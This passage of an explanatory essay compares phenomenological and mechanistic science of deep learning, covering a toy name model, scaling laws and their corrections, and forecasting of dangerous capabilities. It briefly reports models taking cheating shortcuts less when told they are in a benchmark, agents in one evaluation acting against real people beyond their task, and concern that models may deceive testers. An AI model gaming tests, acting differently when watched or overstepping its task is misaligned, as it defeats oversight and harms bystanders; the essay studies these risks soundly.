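# Phenomenological and mechanistic science of deep learning, and what each offers AI safety

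## How a model is trained and what safety work needs to predict

Deep learning is a method of building software by training a neural network, a long calculation whose outcome depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The trained network is called a model. Today's chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, which learn to predict text. Programmers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the numbers, so researchers have to study the finished model to find out what it can do. Some look for regularities in its measured behaviour, which is phenomenological science, and others trace how the parts of the network produce that behaviour, which is mechanistic science. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, use both because they need to anticipate a model's abilities and misbehaviour before these do damage.

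### A model that predicts names

In February 2026, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains a very small language model by the same basic steps as a large one. The model trains on about 32,000 first names. The program first cuts the names into tokens, the units of text that a language model takes in and predicts. Here each letter is a token, and a 27th token marks where a name begins and ends. Large models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, mostly common words and fragments of rarer ones.

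The model predicts the next token from the ones before it. Given "e", "m", "m", it computes 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. If the name in the training data is "emma", the right answer is "a". The loss on that prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to "a". A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. The average loss over all the positions in a name measures how badly the model predicted the name.

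The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and microgpt has 4,192 of them. They start out random, so the untrained model does about as well as guessing evenly among 27 tokens, which gives a loss of about 3.3. Training then repeats one operation, gradient descent. For every parameter, the program calculates the gradient: how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. A gradient of 4 means that adding 0.001 to the parameter adds about 0.004 to the loss, so the program lowers that parameter. It adjusts all the parameters together by the rule

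θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

where θ is the list of parameters, ∇L is the list of gradients of the loss L, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. (Karpathy's program uses a common refinement that also takes recent gradients into account.) After 1,000 steps, with one name per step, the loss has fallen to about 2.37. In terms of probability, the model has gone from giving the correct letter a typical chance of 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11. That is enough for it to generate plausible names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

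To compute the 27 scores, microgpt turns each incoming token into a list of 16 numbers and passes the list through a layer, which modifies it. The numbers that the network computes between the token and the scores are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so that the model can use the earlier letters when it processes the second "m" of "emma". The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the activations at each position, each a short list of numbers. It compares the current position's query with the key at every position so far, converts how well they match into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In Karpathy's example, the query matches recent vowels, so the key of the "e" would match well, and the information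 that there was a vowel there would move to the second "m". Microgpt runs four of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters. The layer's second part is a small network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing activations instead of replacing them.

Large language models are bigger versions of this design, the transformer. They have more than 100 layers and use a list of more than 10,000 numbers at each position, according to Karpathy. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for download in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters (Willison, 2026), about 180 million times as many as microgpt. Large models also learn from more data, and Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Compute, the number of arithmetic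 operations in training, rises roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to predict the result of a training run before they pay for it, and the scaling laws that relate loss to model size, data and compute developed in response to that need.

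### From completing text to following instructions

Everything described so far is pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage. It produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, developers replace the general text with selected conversations and continue training with the same loss. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and people, another model or an automatic check score them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the model of names, fine-tuning might mean further training on only Italian names, and reinforcement learning might mean rewarding names that a panel of parents liked.

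Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that models learn many of their abilities in pretraining, and that common kinds of post-training mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. These positions are partly compatible, because post-training can matter in practice even if it adds no new ability. Users and attackers care a great deal whether a model succeeds on the first attempt or the hundredth. This is a problem for prediction because the pretraining loss, the most predictable measure in the field, leaves out a stage that affects what people can do with the model.

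Nobody writes the model's abilities into it at either stage. Microgpt learns that names often start with a consonant, that "q" and "u" tend to go together and that three consonants in a row are rare, but none of these rules is in its code. The same program will learn to produce city names if it is trained on a file of them. A large model learns translation, programming and chemistry through the same process, and its developers find out how well it does each by testing it.

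*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that they know the exact equation of training. Few sciences have such access to their subject. The paper argues that models are still hard to understand because they are complex. Billions of parameters influence one another through training, on data that nobody can describe simply. Engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. A complete record of a model's parameters is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour, just as a reader could not tell from a list of microgpt's 4,192 parameters which names it tends to produce.

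### Four prediction problems

**What will the next, larger model be able to do?** In early 2026 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic wrote that it was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model's successor had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the new model for this; the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, checked the company's account against about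 fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also found a major advance in exploit development.

How sudden the change looks depends on the measure. Another of Anthropic's tests grades the crashes that a model can cause in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many low-severity crashes as Opus 4.6, but it reached the top grade, full control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. Two successes in several hundred attempts are almost no help in predicting how well the next model will do, but a count of easier successes might have shown a trend.

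**When will a dangerous ability arrive?** The date depends on how fast developers build and release models, as well as on what each model can do. The clearest recent case is help with cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can break into computer systems. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

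A forecaster would have had to decide which of these events counted as the arrival. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Regulators are nevertheless starting to ask for such forecasts. In April 2026 the European Commission discussed a proposal to require AI companies to estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest tier of large-scale risk reached by any of their existing models, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

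**How will an existing model act in rare or new situations?** Anyone with access to the model can test it, but tests cover only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which, in a small number of runs, AI agents used the internet access that testers had given them to act against real people, well beyond their task.

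Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing alone. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. A model with a rate just below that would still fail nearly 3,000 times in a million uses. This limit applies only if the uses resemble the tests. For a situation unlike any in the tests, such as a new tool or a new kind of instruction, a forecaster needs some other reason to expect the good behaviour to carry over.

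**Does good behaviour in tests reflect how the model acts elsewhere?** More testing would help with rare events, but it helps much less if the test changes the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that invited cheating by an obvious shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how a test's wording could produce a reassuring result.

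Safety tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, since peralice's added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. Either way, nobody can correct a test score by assuming that models always behave better when watched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.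 Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting, but most of its evidence comes only after people have begun to rely on the model.

### What a useful prediction contains

A useful forecast names a quantity and the conditions for measuring it, such as the share of attempts in which a model will finish AISI's 32-step attack within 100 million tokens. The token limit matters because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A forecast that the next model will be "much better at hacking" gives a defender little to plan with, and it is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong. For the problems about existing models, the natural quantity is a rate, such as harmful actions per million uses, or the difference between the rate in tests and the rate in real use.

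The forecast also needs a range of error. Even a direct measurement has a wide range when the sample is small. For example, 3 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A forecast for a model that does not exist yet should usually be even less certain. Decision-makers need to know the range because they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A government might reasonably prepare for an ability that has a 10% chance of arriving within the year, but it can make that choice only if the forecaster reports that probability.

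How early a warning must come depends on what people need to do with it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and the company's disclosure policy gives them up to 135 days before it publishes the details. A correct forecast one month ahead would have come too late for those maintainers. A company deciding whether to release a finished model needs less notice, perhaps a few weeks, but it needs the forecast before release, when it has no record of real use.

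## What makes a science phenomenological or mechanistic

A forecaster needs a reason to expect that a pattern in past models will continue in the next one. The reason can be that the pattern has held many times before, or it can be an explanation of what produces the pattern. Physics has well-known examples of both, and deep learning researchers often compare their work to them.

### Kepler's and Boyle's laws

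In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a rule that he had found in the planetary observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. If T is the time a planet takes to circle the sun and a is, roughly, its average distance from the sun, then

T² = k a³

with the same k for every planet. With T in years and a in multiples of the Earth's distance, k is 1, so a planet four times as far out as the Earth takes eight years to go round. Kepler fitted this rule to the data and could not derive it. Isaac Newton could, in 1687. For a circular orbit, the sun's gravitational pull has to equal the force that keeps the planet turning:

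GMm/a² = 4π²ma/T²

where M is the sun's mass, m is the planet's mass and G is a constant. Rearranging gives T² = (4π²/GM) a³. The planet's mass cancels, which is why one k works for all the planets, and k depends on the mass at the centre. An astronomer with only Kepler's rule would have to measure k afresh for the moons of Jupiter. With Newton's derivation, Jupiter's mass is enough.

Robert Boyle's gas law of 1662 has a similar history. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. Two centuries later, physicists derived this from the motion of molecules. Their kinetic theory gives PV = ⅓Nmv², where N is the number of molecules, m is the mass of each and v² is the average of their squared speeds. The right-hand side stays constant at a fixed temperature. Halving the volume doubles the pressure because the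 molecules hit each part of the wall twice as often. The derivation assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another, so it also shows that Boyle's law should fail in strongly compressed gases.

Simon and colleagues list both laws among many that scientists found as regularities before explaining them, and they expect deep learning to produce more such laws. As Kepler and Boyle left them, these laws are phenomenological, meaning that they describe regularities between measured quantities and were fitted to data without being derived from the system's parts. (This sense is unrelated to phenomenology in philosophy, the study of conscious experience.) A mechanistic explanation describes how a system's parts and their interactions produce a behaviour, and researchers test it by intervening on the parts. Kinetic theory comes close to explaining Boyle's law mechanistically,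 but Newton's derivation of Kepler's law doesn't, because it treats each planet as a single body and leaves open how the sun's pull reaches it. A law can therefore have a derivation but no mechanistic explanation, as some laws of deep learning do.

### What philosophers require of an explanation

Cartwright (1983), in *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, argued that phenomenological laws, rather than the deeper theories expected to replace them, are true of real cases. For example, Newton's law of gravitation, taken alone, gives the wrong motion for a body that also carries an electric charge or meets air resistance. In Cartwright's view, scientists explain something by building a model from which they can derive the phenomenological law, and the model need not be consistent with the theory it borrows from. Cartwright also accepted claims about particular causes when experimenters had tested them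 on concrete processes, and held that nobody can explain or intervene in nature without such claims. In deep learning, this view would favour a well-measured scaling law, or a well-tested claim about one part of one model, over a general theory of learning.

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a paper in the philosophy of biology, defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. In a complete description of a mechanism A → B → C, each arrow stands for a known activity.

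This standard is hard to meet even for microgpt, the tiny model that generates names. Suppose it has learned to expect an "a" after "emm". A mechanistic explanation might be that the key at the "e" matches the query at the second "m", so attention gives the "e" a large weight. The value at the "e" then moves to the second "m", where the second part of the layer uses it to raise the score for "a". Showing that attention gives the "e" a large weight would establish only the first of these steps.

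Knowing a mechanism helps researchers answer "what if" questions. Machamer and colleagues point out that no general law covers how proteins bind to DNA. A biologist who knows how cells build proteins can still work out what would happen if one letter of the DNA were different. Safety researchers want to answer the same kind of question about situations that no test has covered. The definition of a mechanism is not exact, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, most philosophers in this tradition do not try to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, and Machamer and colleagues did not claim that every explanation describes one.

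Kaplan and Craver set a stricter standard in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism and its equations correspond to causal relations among them. One of their cases is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of two-handed movement. People who wag their index fingers in alternation, faster and faster, suddenly switch to moving them symmetrically. The model reproduces the switch, but its main variable is the difference in timing between the fingers, which is not a part of the brain. By this standard, the model describes the switch but doesn't explain it, however well it predicts. A scaling law would also fail the test, since the number of parameters is a property of the whole network and not a component that performs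 a function.

The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice replied in 2014 that some explanations work by showing which details do not matter. Water, oil and air consist of different molecules, yet they obey the same equations of flow, and so does a toy model in which identical particles hop around a grid. They all behave alike because molecular details do not affect the flow at large scales, so anything with a few basic properties flows in the same way. A more accurate description of water molecules would not explain this similarity. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argued that neuroscience itself contains an explanation of this kind, and that Kaplan and Craver's framework cannot accommodate it.

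Lange (2015) argued in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that Batterman and Rice cannot account for why the grid seems to help explain the water but the water does not explain the grid. Lange also thought that their view might turn out to be a more ordinary one, in which the grid explains the water because the two share certain features.

Some regularities in deep learning raise the same issue. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Tracing the circuits of one network would not explain why the others agree with it. A good explanation would have to show why the architecture makes so little difference, and probably also identify something the networks share, such as their training data. Lange's objection therefore changes what a complete explanation would contain, but it does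 not show that every explanation must map onto components.

### Two questions behind the contrast

People who contrast phenomenological with mechanistic science often conflate what a description is about with what supports it. A description can be about aggregates, which summarise a whole model or many models, or about components, such as attention heads and directions in the activations. Its support can be a fit to data, a derivation from something more basic, or an experiment that changes a part and records the effect. The subject of a description and the kind of support it has vary independently.

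| Case | What it describes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Aggregate: loss against model size, data or compute | Fit to data |
| Limit of 2/(learning rate) on sharpness | Aggregate: the curvature of the loss | Measurement and a partial derivation |
| Probe | Component: information in the activations | Fit to data |
| Steering vector | Component: a direction in the activations | Intervention, with the steps in between unknown |
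| Attention circuit | Components: connected attention heads | Intervention on the individual links |

A scaling law is phenomenological on both counts, and an attention circuit is mechanistic on both. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how researchers reach a result like the circuit. They break an ability down into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and manipulate the parts to check the assignment. The other three cases are harder to classify.

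A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, such as whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. It shows that the activations correlate with the property, but the model may never use that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal structure explains behaviour only once researchers have shown its effect on the model's output. By that test, a probe on its own is phenomenological, though people often count it as mechanistic because it looks inside the model. It can predict well, as Kepler's rule did, but its past accuracy is the only reason to trust it in new conditions.

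A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Because this is an intervention, the evidence it provides is causal. But researchers see only the change they made and the resulting behaviour, not the steps that connect them. The vector may also act through a mechanism that the model never uses in normal operation. Steering can therefore control a model reliably without explaining why the model behaves as it does when it isn't steered.

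The limit on sharpness is a different kind of mixture. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Suppose that the loss along that direction is ½sθ², where s is the sharpness and θ is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is then sθ, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

θ(new) = θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ

If s is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 25, the factor is −1.5, and θ goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25. In experiments that Simon and colleagues review, the sharpness of networks trained on all their data at every step rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it.

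Theorists can thus derive the value of the limit, but they have derived the rise towards it only for simplified networks. To explain why training does not diverge, they have had to study how real losses depart from this parabola. The argument involves no neurons or attention heads. The result is a partly derived law about an aggregate quantity, so it is closer to Newton's account of orbits than to a circuit-level explanation.

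For similar reasons, "bottom-up" does not mean the same as "mechanistic". Simon and colleagues call a theory bottom-up if it starts from the mathematics of training, and top-down if it starts from an observation and tries to explain it. Theories of infinitely wide networks are bottom-up in this sense, but they describe the whole population of neurons, not what any single neuron does. Some other writers on the physics of AI reverse the terms and call work that starts from observation bottom-up, so the terms don't reliably indicate what a researcher is doing.

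Mechanistic work often starts from behaviour. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it, a mistake that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted. Researchers found neurons in the network that respond both to images and to written words, which made the error easy to understand and similar errors easy to predict. In Kästner and Crook's account, the mistake was discovered before it was explained, so the case is better evidence that studying mechanisms can explain failures than that it can reveal them in advance.

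Williams and colleagues find the usual contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research misleading. Many different algorithms can produce the same correct answers, and careful tests of where a model fails help researchers work out which one it uses. A mechanism also does not have to be at the lowest level. Biologists describe mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules, one nested inside another, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to treat the smallest as the most real. The best way to divide up a network depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling its output or detecting deception.

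### The physics, biology and psychology of deep learning

Safety researchers were calling for a science of deep learning some years before the current proposals. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wanted it to combine interpretability with predictions from what developers know before training, such as the architecture, data and compute. Hobbhahn's main worry was deception. If a model 100 times larger than today's might deceive its testers, passing their tests would mean little, and researchers would need another way to predict its behavior. Hobbhahn thought decent educated guesses were a realistic first goal.

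In April 2026 Simon and colleagues proposed dividing the science of deep learning into a physics, a biology and a psychology. The physics is learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, the search for features and circuits in trained networks. The psychology is the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They think all three will probably be necessary, with the biology connecting the other two. Learning mechanics can be exact, but it is too low-level to deal with meaning. They point out that nobody can write a formula for distinguishing a dog from a cat using the pixels of a photograph. Interpretability deals with meaning, but it is still largely qualitative, and its researchers have not agreed on a definition of a mechanistic description. Many of them assume that a network stores intermediate results as features, that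 its layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms a person could understand.

This scheme divides research differently from the distinction between phenomenological and mechanistic work. Learning mechanics, despite its name, is mainly about aggregates. A scaling law for loss belongs to the physics and a trend in hacking ability to the psychology, although both are phenomenological. Safety researchers mostly need to predict psychology in this sense, such as whether a model can carry out an attack or behaves differently during a test. Results from the physics or the biology help them only if someone can show how those results relate to behaviour.

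Ziming Liu had argued a few months earlier that it was premature to speak of a Newtonian mechanics of AI. *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (Liu, 2025) compares AI research to the study of planetary motion, in which Brahe observed the planets, Kepler found their laws and Newton explained those laws. Liu places AI largely at Brahe's stage, and considers even its observations primitive because most researchers track only a handful of performance scores. Developers can use scaling laws to improve their models without first understanding them, which Liu calls a "cognitive debt" that the field will have to repay.

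Liu blames this partly on what journals and conferences accept. A paper needs either a performance gain or a good story, meaning a phenomenon that appears in many settings or is very surprising. Researchers discard observations that offer neither. Liu would like them to publish partial results from small experiments, ideally run in a single notebook on an ordinary processor, and to measure the same toy model in many different ways.

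Liu's phenomenology includes fitting curves to the scores of large models, but also studying the components of a network and events within a single training run. One such event is grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. *Physics of AI* (2026) classes the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, as a "biology-like" phenomenon, meaning one that often depends on the training data. It classes statistics of the weight matrices as "physics-like" because they often don't depend on that data. Liu considers a phenomenon understood when predictions about it broadly agree with new experiments. This standard is looser than Kaplan and Craver's, and their example of the wagging fingers could meet it.

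Liu is more optimistic about what phenomenology could lead to. *What's the difference*, another of Liu's essays from 2026, argues that AI is in principle easier to explain than nature, because researchers know its basic parts and can observe all of them. Small-scale mechanisms must therefore be able to explain any large-scale behaviour, but Liu admits having no idea yet how to find explanations that are also simple and useful. A phenomenon found in a toy model may also become stronger, fade, or turn into something else in a large one, and Liu is openly betting that enough such phenomena will not fade.

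The comparison with Brahe fits research on misbehaviour better than research on loss. Researchers already have formulas for loss like Kepler's, and they have partly derived the sharpness limit, as Newton derived Kepler's laws. Evaluators have many measurements of misbehaviour, such as the gaps between tests and real use, but few formulas that connect them.

A formula that fits well may still hold only in a narrow range of settings. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that deep learning has dependable regularities, such as the tendency of models to improve with more compute, but finds that most of them hold only in closely related settings. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, describes both a falling stone and the orbit of the Moon. Nguyen attributes the limited reach of theory to the complexity of networks and their training data. Because precise theoretical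 predictions are often unavailable, researchers usually start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there. A regularity found this way may well extend to a much larger model or a new kind of task, but its fit to existing results does not show how far it extends.

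## Scaling laws for loss

The best evidence of how far a fitted regularity can extend comes from the loss of language models. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of a model that may need thousands of times as much compute. They don't need to know what happens inside the models to do this. The method has produced some very accurate forecasts and one expensive mistake.

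### The formula and its constants

At the AI company DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants. E is the loss remaining with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, many different words can follow "My name is". A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training data.

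The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The size and data terms are power laws, so each doubling of N or D multiplies the corresponding term by a fixed fraction. For the size term, that fraction is 2^(−0.34), or about 0.79. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much data. Each term is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend.

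DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a smaller model, Chinchilla, that they planned to train on more data for about the same compute. The formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
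| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its extra data lowers the loss by more. The net drop looks tiny, and corresponds to a rise from 13.6% to 14.4% in the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

### The best split between size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Training compute is usually approximated as C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of 6 by counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and calculating the gradients takes about four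 more operations. The approximation leaves out some of the computation in attention, so it is less accurate for models that process very long texts.

With C fixed, D must equal C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−aA/N^(a+1) + bB(6/C)^b N^(b−1) = 0

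Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At the best split, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. For Gopher the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so extra tokens would have helped about four times as much as extra parameters. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)).

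If a and b are equal, both exponents are one half. A developer with 100 times the compute should then build a model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much data. The fitted a and b differ slightly, giving an exponent of about 0.46 for model size.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated this exponent in two ways that do not depend on the formula. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and noted which size had the lowest loss. This gave an exponent of 0.49, and the other method gave 0.50. All three estimates imply that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate.

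### The law that gave the wrong split

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had given developers very different advice. They had trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Developers took this seriously, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. That is fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' results.

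Kaplan and colleagues knew that their equations could not hold forever, because at a large enough scale the loss predicted from compute fell below what the slowly growing data would allow. They estimated that this would happen at around 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. Within about two years, Gopher was trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which is inside the estimated range.

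Chinchilla was the direct test of the more even split. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had an improved optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates, and because DeepMind had only these two large runs to compare. Later work has nevertheless supported the more even split.

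Kaplan's team had smooth measurements but drew the wrong advice from them. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy with Chinchilla to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in a large model, but they can be half of them in a model with about 20 million. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embeddings from the count, and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. When parameters are counted this way, the true relation is not a power law, but it looks like one over a limited range.

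Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the question by training models. They first reproduced the method Kaplan's team had used, without the correction that team had applied to its result, and got an exponent of about 0.85. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered it to 0.70. Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, lowered it to 0.60. Kaplan's team had used the same long warmup for every model, so the small ones needed extra tokens to get through it. Finally, tuning the learning rate and other settings separately for each model size lowered the exponent to about 0.50.

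Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed a different setting, the way the learning rate falls later in training, but Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference to the split. Their results differ from Pearce and Song's on how much the training settings mattered compared with the counting. Both groups trace the error to the small models, where choices that hardly affect a large model can shift the result.

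Extrapolation magnifies a small bias of this kind. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 changes the recommended model size by a factor of nearly five. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates from the two fitted laws that, at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the older split needs 1.75 times as much compute as the Chinchilla split to reach the same loss. At the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, it needs 4 times as much.

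### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla formula also contained mistakes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) checked the fit without access to the underlying data, by reconstructing 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original graphs. The published formula fitted these points badly.

Part of the problem was that Hoffmann's team rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper's range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was a visible sign of trouble, because a range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

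Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit is

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

With the original constants, even unrounded, the best model for Gopher's compute has about 40 billion parameters. With the new constants, it has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the Chinchilla that DeepMind built. DeepMind had estimated a range of 40 to 70 billion parameters and chose the top of it, partly for practical reasons. The new constants also reduce Chinchilla's predicted loss advantage over Gopher from about 0.06 to 0.03.

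Some of the constants are still poorly known. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value. Predictions within the range of the data are less uncertain than this suggests, because a higher estimate of B comes with a higher estimate of b, and their effects largely cancel. The constants also depend on the training text and how developers tokenize it, so they are not universal. In a summary also titled *Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt*, Epoch AI warned that many results based on the old values might need revising.

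Epoch AI considers the full formula more useful than a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters because it gives the loss for any choice of N and D. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to many users also cares about the cost of running it. By the corrected formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take about half as much. Developers now often train small models on well over 20 tokens per parameter to reduce running costs.

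### Predicting GPT-4

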